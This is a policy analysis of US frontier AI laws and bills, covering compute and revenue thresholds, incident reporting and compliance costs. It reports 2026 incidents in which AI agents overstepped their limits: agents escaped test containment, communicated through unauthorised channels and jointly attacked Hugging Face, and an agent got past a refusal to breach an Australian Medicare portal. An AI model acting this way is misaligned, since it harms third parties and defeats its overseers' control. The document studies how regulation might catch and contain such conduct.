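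In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models after further incidents and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

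These cases suggest that companies sometimes put safety before speed. They also show the main advantage of voluntary action. OpenAI's engineers knew what had gone wrong and could stop the training without waiting for an official order. Anthropic had argued in February that a lone pause could make the world less safe, yet in November it postponed a training stage for six weeks when doing so did little to weaken its position.

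But most of these pauses followed one or more accidents, when a company had strong reasons of its own to stop. Another attack could have brought lawsuits, angry customers and stricter laws. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best counterexample, since OpenAI held it back before release. But few businesses would want to buy an agent that exceeded its instructions, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. None of the pauses tested what a company would do if a dangerous model were very profitable, its customers were happy with it and a rival was about to release something similar. Anthropic's February revision suggests that a promise made years earlier would offer little protection then.

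### Making a promise harder to drop

Pledges have done more good as models for legislation than as commitments in themselves. Within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and legislators in California and New York later required large developers to publish similar frameworks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi criticises the company for giving up firm commitments but credits it with spreading the idea. The early policies gave legislators a working example and made it difficult for the industry to claim that such plans were impractical.

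*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the central problem with relying on voluntary commitments, which is that the laboratories themselves define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and revise their commitments. Outside auditors can help judge safety, but the laboratories' freedom to revise their commitments needs a separate remedy.

Anthropic's policy lets a new version take effect the day the company publishes it. A six-month notice period for any change that weakens a safety commitment would give employees, customers and legislators time to respond. Companies could still strengthen their policies immediately. In a real emergency they might need an exception, which an outside reviewer could approve.

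Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly, for instance after six months, on what they have done to keep each promise. On that schedule, companies would report on the evaluator pledges by mid-March 2027 and on the Accord by the end of that month. Each report could name the evaluator or auditor, describe what they were allowed to examine, and list any recommendation the company rejected.

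## Which models and companies are covered: compute, revenue and spending thresholds

California, New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all start their definition of a frontier developer with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations. They then use revenue, or revenue and spending, to decide which companies have the heaviest duties. The AI Kill Switch Act uses only dollar thresholds.

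The 10^26 figure is older than these texts. It matches the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. President Biden signed that order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Developers can estimate compute before training starts, which makes it a practical measure for a threshold. It is also a rough guide to capability. As developers use more compute to train larger models on more data, the models' errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly. But two models trained with the same compute can still differ a great deal in capability.

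Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the state should look for a threshold that developers can apply before training, that is simple, and whose result outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is easy to apply before training and fairly simple, but hard for outsiders to verify.

The usual estimate for a language model is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

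Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the threshold. Training it on 50 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The model would cross the threshold at about 42 trillion tokens.

The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many large models are a fraction of the total. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 9 × 10^24 operations. Someone who knew only the total number of parameters would get 1.8 × 10^26, which is 20 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the compute threshold.

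Another method estimates training compute from the hardware. If a developer runs 30,000 chips for 100 days, and each averages 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the total is just over 10^26 operations. Outsiders may know roughly how many chips a data centre holds, but they seldom know how long a company used them to train a particular model.

The leading American developers generally do not publish training compute for their 2026 models, and no state requires the figure in a transparency report. New York and Illinois will keep registers of large developers, but these will not show which models passed the threshold. States could fix much of this by requiring developers to disclose in each report whether the model passed 10^26 operations, which would tell competitors very little.

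### How the line ages

Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for language models had been halving about every eight months, or falling nearly threefold a year. If it falls threefold a year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after.

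Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, which no publicly known model had reached at the time. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell threefold each year, matching a model trained at the threshold would take about 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years, less than 4 percent of the original amount. The rate is uncertain, though. Epoch estimated that the compute needed halves every 5 to 14 months or so, which means it could fall by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 28 over two years. That estimate is based on how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may spread to models trained with less compute at a different rate.

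Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed the threshold, but that analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the best models of their time.

A fixed threshold can therefore end up covering models that are no longer at the frontier while missing models as capable as the ones that first worried legislators. Legislators should raise the threshold as the frontier moves if the law is meant to cover the most advanced models, and lower it if the law is meant to cover every model that could contribute to a catastrophe.

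SB 53 is closer to the first approach. In its findings, the legislature refers to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledges that those companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. That may happen fairly soon. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 operations, and the compute needed to reach it falls threefold each year, a model below the threshold could have that ability in about 25 months.

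### What the count leaves out

None of these laws and bills counts the compute used when people run a model. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. For a model with 400 billion parameters, using a million tokens on one problem takes about 8 × 10^17 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the threshold. Adding this compute to the training total would make little sense, because the developer cannot know in advance how much its customers will use. Compute used after training matters more for safety tests, which should give the model as much time as a determined attacker could give it.

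The laws count reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer trains it on what worked, but they don't specify exactly what to include. Suppose the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations then produces 60 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best 10 trillion. Producing the attempts takes 4.8 × 10^25 operations and training on the best ones takes 2.4 × 10^25. The total is 1.08 × 10^26, just above the threshold, but it drops to 6 × 10^25 if the developer doesn't count the operations used to produce the attempts. The statutes refer to "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes producing the attempts, though a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to argue otherwise.

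It can also be unclear whether a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model is covered, because the compute count includes the original training run. California and New York require that a frontier developer has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. This should exclude a start-up that makes small changes to a large open-weight model. The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's Act and the FRONTIER Act lack those words, so the start-up's position under them is less clear.

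Distillation is a bigger gap. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens generated by a much larger model takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about 1 percent of the threshold. A frontier developer that does this remains a frontier developer, but its safety framework and transparency reports need not cover the small model. The laws may not reach another company that does the same.

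New York's legislature tried to close this gap with a clause covering distilled models, but the governor's amendment dropped it. National Law Review still advised companies with more than $500 million in revenue that distilling a frontier model would bring them under the RAISE Act. The amended text published by the New York State Senate does not support that advice. Restoring the clause would be worthwhile, though the state would struggle to prove distillation if a company had merely collected AI-written text from the internet.

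Most of these texts also leave out specialised models. Biden's order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act cover only foundation models, defined as models trained on broad data and suited to many kinds of task. A model that can only design viruses would fall outside all four even if its training took 10^27 operations. The AI Kill Switch Act is not limited to foundation models, but its cost and revenue tests would still apply. Newsom's veto message raised concerns about both small and specialised models, and lowering the compute threshold would address only the small ones.

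### Revenue, spending and capability

The revenue test in California, New York and Illinois is more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. Total revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are, but it shows whether the company can afford to comply, and SB 53 accordingly describes the intended group as "well-resourced" developers.

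New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster notes that the later switch to California's revenue test narrowed the group of companies that count as large developers.

The companies that dropped out are those with plenty of investors' money but few customers. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. It is not publicly known whether it has trained a model above the compute threshold. If it had done so that year, it would have counted as a small developer under a revenue test.

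The calendar-year rule also delays coverage. A company that earned nothing in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer in these states until 1 January 2028.

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would usually cover such a company much sooner. It uses 36-month totals for revenue and AI spending, recalculated every month. Spending includes training, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it. But because a large developer must also have earned more than $50 million in revenue, a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a safety framework. Its models could still be dangerous to use internally or attractive to thieves, so Congress would do better to drop the revenue condition for large developers.

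A cost test for models, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, has a different weakness, which is that coverage depends on the price of computing. With the chips in the earlier example, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $139 million, which is above the bill's $100 million threshold. If the price fell to $1, the same training would cost about $69 million and the model would no longer be covered.

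A capability test would fit the law's purpose better than a compute threshold, because the law is meant to address what a model can do. But the result comes only after training, and testers still cannot reliably rule out a dangerous ability. The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but lets the developer argue otherwise and lets officials designate models trained with less compute. An American law could likewise use compute as the usual trigger and also cover any model that showed dangerous abilities on a specified test. Someone would still have to test the models below the compute threshold, and a small developer might be tempted not to.

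### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for "entity-based" regulation in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They proposed selecting companies by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research and development, and regulating how each company manages risk across its work. Banking law is roughly similar, since regulators examine a bank's overall risk controls as well as particular loans.

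The approach is suited to several risks that a compute threshold misses. A company's security, its supervision of agents and its use of unreleased models affect every model it has. Under this approach, it also matters less whether the company produced a capability through a long training run, reinforcement learning or distillation.

Under the existing laws, a company's revenue or spending matters only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Even then, its framework has to cover only its frontier models. If a large developer used better methods to build its next model with 6 × 10^25 operations, the developer would still be covered, but its framework would not have to apply to that model, even though it might be the developer's most capable.

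A spending threshold can also cover the wrong companies. A carmaker could put $1 billion into driver-assistance software that poses no risk of the kind these laws address. The stronger objection is that small companies can copy abilities that others spent billions to develop. A spending threshold would not cover a ten-person firm that distils a big spender's model and publishes the weights.

A company test therefore works better as an addition than as a replacement. Once a company qualifies, its framework could cover every general-purpose model about as capable as its frontier models, even those trained with less compute. A separate capability test could cover dangerous models from smaller firms.

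### One developer under five texts

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $280 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. Over the past three years, the developer has earned $300 million in revenue and spent $2 billion on AI development.

| | Model test | Company test for the main duties | This developer | Who may change the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Frontier developer, but not large | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
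| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Frontier developer, but not large | Legislature, on advice from the new state office |
| SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Frontier developer, but not large | Legislature, on advice from the state's disaster agency |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Large frontier developer | Under Secretary of Commerce, but only upwards |
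| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million of computing at cloud prices | At least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous calendar year | Not covered | Secretary of Homeland Security, in either direction |

In all three states, the developer would have to publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents. It would not need a safety framework, and Illinois would not require an audit. The FRONTIER Act would require both a framework and an audit, which is more sensible for a company that has spent $2 billion on AI.

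Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the model would meet the cost test but the company would earn too little to be covered, so the Secretary of Homeland Security could not order it to shut the model down, even after a serious loss of control. But the bill could cover a company that had trained no model, because the definition from the US House of Representatives includes operators of systems that incorporate a covered model, as long as they offer the model to others and earn $500 million from it.

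Small changes in the developer's position could change which rules apply to it. If its revenue reached $600 million in 2027, it would become a large developer in all three states on 1 January 2028. If it had sold nothing, it would fall to the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier. If better methods had let it train an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations, none of the four texts with a compute threshold would cover it, as long as it had never started training a larger model.

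### Who may move the lines

In all three states, only the legislature can change the thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, taking federal and international thresholds into account. Its first report is due when legislators could be considering the November proposals for amending SB 53. New York's new office will report annually from 2028 and the Illinois agency from 2029, each including any changes it recommends. The New York office can also write rules to implement the RAISE Act, but it probably cannot use them to change a number in the statute.

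The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, and would allow the Under Secretary to raise them by regulation but not lower them. This limit could prevent the Under Secretary from following the bill's instruction to set thresholds that include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations proved able to help someone make a biological weapon, Congress would have to pass another law to cover models of that size.

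States might be unable to regulate developers below the federal threshold. As introduced, the bill forbids new state duties on AI developers in three areas, and a court could apply that ban to these smaller developers too. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's proposed revision would keep state laws that are more protective. That should leave states more room to cover smaller models.

Letting officials raise the threshold makes sense because ordinary models will keep crossing it. Barring them from lowering it also protects small companies from duties that Congress never voted to impose on them. The AI Kill Switch Act offers much less of this protection. It would require the Secretary to update both of its coverage definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The factors to consider include the burden on small businesses, a model's capabilities and how the developer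 makes its weights available, but the bill sets no minimum or maximum.

Congress could instead set a range, such as 10^25 to 10^27 operations, and let officials adjust the threshold within it after public notice. Developers would know the lowest threshold that could apply to them, and officials could lower it to cover a dangerous smaller model without waiting for a new statute.

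## Two incidents of 2026 tested against the rules

OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health portal in June 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July. Neither event killed anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, so both show how American rules apply to failures short of catastrophe. Only SB 53 was in force at the time.

### What happened and who found out

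The attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing several models' cybersecurity skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The company attributed the attack mainly to an unreleased research model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. METR counted about 1,200 agents in the test, of which about 700 joined the attack.

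Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) describes how OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, after an internal investigation, to ask for a protective step that Hugging Face had already taken. OpenAI (2026) told the public the next day.

The Australian case took much longer to come out. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending took public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government released in November, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past training and test runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency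 that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it.

The email went to a public tip-off address, and the agency did not notice it for almost 36 hours. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and Anthony Albanese announced it five days later.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The agent did reach aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agents' visits to three other government sites appeared normal. But by early October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government sites, some of it non-public.

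### How each text would treat them

The table assumes that every law and bill was in force, that the models were above any compute threshold, and that OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July and the Medicare breach on 12 August.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Power to halt the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Arguably reportable, by 4 August | Not reportable | None |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Arguably reportable, by 23 July | Not reportable | None |
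| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Reportable, by 23 July | Arguably reportable, by 15 August | Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophic risk was imminent |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Probably reportable; no public text | Unclear; no public text | Unclear; no public text |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Secretary of Homeland Security, if the incident was covered |

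SB 53's loss-of-control clause requires death or bodily injury, so it covers neither incident. Its clause on stolen or altered model weights has the same condition, and another clause requires a catastrophe. Baker Botts noted in November that none of the incidents that leading laboratories had recently disclosed had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

The remaining clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. OpenAI has acknowledged that the models communicated through unauthorised channels, but breaking a rule is not always deception. The clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but this exclusion probably would not help OpenAI, because these tests were meant to measure cybersecurity skills. The behaviour must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and hundreds of agents jointly attacking another company is good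 evidence of one. The attack on Hugging Face probably meets the definition, but the developer decides first whether it does, and OpenAI could disagree in good faith. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so the same doubt would arise there.

The Medicare breach is a clearer case under state law, and no state would have required a report. The agent got around a government website's restrictions, but nothing public suggests that it deceived OpenAI.

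The FRONTIER Act removes most of this uncertainty in the Hugging Face incident because it makes any "loss of control" of a frontier model reportable. The House text also requires each report to state whether the incident involved internal use, so a developer could hardly argue that unreleased models are exempt. The Medicare breach is harder to classify because the agent was doing the research OpenAI had given it, but by a method OpenAI had not approved, and the bill does not specify whether that counts as losing control.

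Trahan's revision may settle the point, but its wording isn't public. A clause covering any unauthorised entry by a developer's model into someone else's system would include both events without anyone having to decide what "control" means. It would also produce more reports. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A federal office could manage that number, especially if minor cases needed only a short form.

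The AI Kill Switch Act fits the July attack worst. Its definition of loss of control, a model pursuing an unintended goal, describes the attack well, but OpenAI would say the attack was part of structured testing, which the bill excludes. The better reading is that testing stops being structured once the models leave the test to attack another company. Even on that reading, the bill would not cover an unreleased research model, because its revenue requirement applies to the system itself and such a model earns nothing. The sponsors could fix this by covering every model a qualifying company uses internally.

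The Medicare agent would raise the same revenue problem, and its goal was the one OpenAI had set. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the breaches happened during an evaluation, so the testing exclusion might also apply.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the Kill Switch bill, has a separate AI Incident Reporting Act with a more useful definition. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about a model that attempts to evade human oversight. The attempt need not succeed or hurt anyone. The bill would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face if the department had designated the model, but it is again doubtful that it would cover the Medicare breach.

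### When the clock would start

OpenAI announced its responsibility for the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it, ahead of every deadline in the table. The deadlines would matter more if they had started to run earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

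Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours begin when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If an engineer had seen in June that agents were outside their test environment, the government could argue that the 72 hours started then, even if the engineer did not think it important. New York's wording allows much the same argument. California counts from discovery of the incident, which better protects a company that was slow to understand what it had seen.

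OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach but found it only because it went back through old runs after the attack on Hugging Face. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have made no difference before then, because OpenAI didn't know about the breach. The reporting deadlines don't oblige a developer to search its logs, although both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require a large developer's framework to explain how it identifies incidents. OpenAI put the cost of its review of about 50 petabytes of data at more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. Regular monitoring while agents are running would find many problems sooner, and probably more cheaply.

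### What a report would have revealed

If the FRONTIER Act had applied and OpenAI had accepted that it had lost control of the Medicare agent, the Commerce Department would have received a report by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But the bill would not require the department or the developer to warn the owner of the affected system, so nobody would have had to tell Australia. Commerce would have to restrict the report to officials with a specific need to know. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. The public would get only anonymised totals once a year, starting by January 2028.

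The three state laws also require developers to report to officials but not to tell the victim. This is a serious omission, because the owner of a system can fix the vulnerability the agent used and check whether anyone else has exploited it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He also said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people early, "even with partial information". Congress could add a requirement to the bill that developers notify the affected organisation by the deadline for notifying the government.

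In September, OpenAI gave itself six business days to publicly disclose incidents that were ready to disclose and 12 for those needing a minor investigation, according to a news report quoted in the Australian documents. That is fairly quick, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready.

In the Hugging Face incident, officials would have learned little from a report on the attack itself that was not in the news a day later. Reports on the earlier escapes would have been far more valuable. OpenAI later reported more than 80 losses of control to California's attorney general. The FRONTIER Act could have required a report on each confirmed case that involved a frontier model, so officials might have seen the pattern before July.

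### What might have prevented them

Even with those reports, officials would have needed to recognise the pattern and respond within weeks. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment of a very large developer after a critical safety incident. A good verifier might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, but the developer could reject the verifier's advice unless the danger became grave enough for an emergency order.

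The Commerce Secretary could have made a reasonable, though debatable, case that the attack on Hugging Face justified such an order. The models had evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, two of the routes to catastrophe that the bill lists. The Secretary would also have had to show a material risk of harm on the bill's catastrophic scale. The attack did far less harm than that, but 700 agents might do much more if they attacked a hospital network or a bank.

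The order could have been narrow, since the bill allows restrictions that depend on whether particular safeguards are in place. The Secretary could have stopped cybersecurity tests of the research model until OpenAI had isolated them properly, without restricting the company's other work. This would have guarded against another attack, but it could have prevented the first one only if officials had acted on the warning signs. The Medicare breach would not have supported any order.

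A rule on containment would have dealt with the cause more directly. OpenAI's technical report concludes that guardrails the company already uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, requiring those guardrails for risky internal tests could have stopped the attack or cut it short without new technology. The conclusion about the guardrails is OpenAI's own, and the outside review has a large gap. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the events of 7–13 July, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI* traces the behaviour behind the attack back to May.

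None of the laws or bills in the table sets a standard for containing agents during tests. SB 53 lets a large developer choose its own precautions for internal use. The FRONTIER Act's list of framework topics includes protecting model weights from theft, but not keeping agents inside a test environment. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, called for containment language in the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The Under Secretary could probably add such a requirement by regulation, because the list of topics is a minimum, but a clear duty in the statute would not depend on who held the job.

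Isolation would not have suited the Medicare agent, which needed the internet for its research. Stopping it would have required either a monitor that detected when the agent went past a refusal or better security on the portal. The portal was an old system, and Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government site.

### The official inquiries

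Australian officials told Gallagher in a briefing on 18 September that the breach was "low impact" and had no regulatory implications. The government has since been considering whether it broke Australian law. Kwon described the breaches as accidental, which could make a criminal case difficult, since computer-crime laws usually require someone to have intended the access.

Several inquiries followed Albanese's announcement. A task force began an urgent review of how the government handles AI-related cyber incidents, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, is helping with a forensic investigation. Parliament's joint select committee on AI heard Kwon's apology on 6 October. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reports that a separate Senate inquiry into AI and data centres asked Sam Altman and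 Dario Amodei to appear.

California's attorney general argued that existing law covers the attack on Hugging Face. His November lawsuit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which depend less on whether OpenAI intended its agents to attack anyone.

The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering mandatory reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI told the joint committee it would welcome such a requirement. The law should probably name one office to receive the reports, because the documents released in November show that OpenAI's email took nine days after it arrived to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

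## What regulation costs developers and innovation

The frontier laws passed so far probably cost the largest developers well under 1 percent of their research spending. This estimate is based on forecasts, because no developer appears to have published what it has spent complying with SB 53. Delayed releases, exposed trade secrets and projects that companies never start could cost much more than the paperwork, but are much harder to measure.

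### Frameworks, reports and fees

The most detailed estimate concerns a European proposal. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) calculated what a June 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act would cost the developer of a general-purpose model. The draft required risk evaluations involving independent experts, technical documentation and a quality management system. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the cost came to about €1.4 million:

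- €644,000 for internal evaluations, assuming five extra staff for just over five months at San Francisco salaries
- €410,000 for outside evaluations
- €360,000 for documentation and quality management

Compliance would cost 0.07 percent of the total investment in such a model, which was nearly €2 billion. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and this comparison helps its case because the €2 billion includes chips that the company could reuse for later models. Compliance would cost about 1 percent of what it takes to rent enough computing for one training run, perhaps $140 million.

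Rinehart (2025), a critic of regulation, arrived at a lower figure in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. He asked several chatbots to read the RAISE bill, which he described as still requiring outside audits. They estimated that a developer would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. Chatbots have no records of how long this work takes, so their estimates are little better than informed guesses.

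Official estimates are not much more reliable. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from frontier developers and estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025) notes in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that three business groups called this far too low. He also cites a federal review of such estimates, which found that one agency had understated a burden by as much as $270 million and another had overstated one by more than 12 million hours.

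These errors would have to be enormous to matter to the biggest companies. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. If a company released six models a year and compliance for each cost ten times The Future Society's estimate, it would spend about €85 million a year. That is less than 1 percent of what OpenAI would spend on research and development in a year at its first-half rate. Under the same pessimistic assumptions, a company with a research budget of $1 billion would spend nearly a tenth of it on compliance.

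Legislators have mostly estimated the costs to government rather than to developers. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that SB 53 would cost the state's Justice Department about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants. That version of the bill still included audits, starting in 2030, but the committee gave no estimate of developers' costs.

A stronger regulator would cost far more. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) examined a proposed ballot initiative for a commission that would certify frontier companies every year and could sometimes delay increases in their models' capabilities. It expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which companies would generally cover through fees and penalties. The yearly fee could reach 0.5 percent of a company's California revenue, or $50 million for a company earning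 $10 billion there. That fee alone could exceed the cost of all the paperwork. The office said the effect on companies' research and investment plans was uncertain.

### Auditors and trade secrets

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of what an audit might cost. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Even at $5,000 a day each, their time would have cost only $90,000. But they worked on seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. A yearly audit like the one Illinois will require has a much broader scope.

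The industry worries more about confidentiality than fees. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice said the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Auditors cannot avoid this risk entirely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which advocates outside audits, defines them as relying on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

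Goyal and colleagues tested how much access auditors need. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how deep each network's access to a model went, how many queries it could make and how large it was. For estimating whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and computing helped more than deeper access. Access was decisive for detecting a developer that had swapped a model's real answer for another. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to one layer of a model's internal calculations helped a great deal, but access to more layers did not always help.

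A company could therefore sometimes protect its secrets by giving auditors more queries or computing power instead. The experiments apply only partly to audits of frontier AI developers, because two of the three used small classifiers and none tested compliance with a safety framework. An auditor checking whether a company ran a promised test mainly needs the company's records.

### The predictions made in 2024

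Opponents of SB 1047 warned that it would drive developers out of California, reduce investment and cripple open-weight models. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and none of these effects is visible. No leading developer appears to have left the state because of it, Anthropic has sold $81 billion of shares, and companies still publish open-weight models.

The lack of an exodus from California after SB 53 is good evidence against the view that any frontier AI law would drive companies out, but poor evidence about the effect SB 1047 would have had. SB 53 left out many of SB 1047's stricter requirements, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, so a company that would have left to escape those requirements did not have that reason to leave.

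Nor does staying in California prove that SB 53 is cheap, because moving to another state would not free a company from it.

Investment totals are an especially bad test because a few giant deals dominate them. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) puts such deals at about 73 percent of the value of AI investment worldwide. It also shows that totals can mislead, since IT infrastructure received 65 percent of AI venture capital in Europe in 2025 but only 28 percent in the EU's member countries. SB 53 could have discouraged dozens of small investments without visibly changing the total.

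The survival of open-weight models also proves little, because most of their publishers may never have had duties under the law. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier version of the bill, stated that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained models above the compute threshold. If a company decided not to train or publish a larger open model because of SB 53, outsiders would probably never hear about it.

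A better test would be to look for training runs that stop just short of 10^26 operations, but researchers cannot do this while developers keep their training compute secret. Another would be to compare release delays at companies just above and below $500 million in revenue, but this would involve very few companies. No test of SB 53 could show how courts would have applied SB 1047's release ban.

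Supporters of regulation have also claimed too much. After Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, wrote that the claim that developers could not follow such rules "was always a lie". The signatures suggest that these companies found the code workable, but not that complying was cheap, since a company might accept a costly code to avoid trouble in a large market, and Meta refused to sign. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, thought the strictest duties in a draft were mostly feasible for big companies, which leaves open how smaller ones would manage.

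### Start-ups that build on frontier models

A start-up does not take on duties under the state laws just by paying for access to someone else's model. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says the same of businesses that buy AI applications. But the developer may pass on some of its compliance costs. If a developer with $600 million in revenue spent $6 million on compliance and raised its prices by 1% to cover it, a start-up that pays it $200,000 a year would pay another $2,000.

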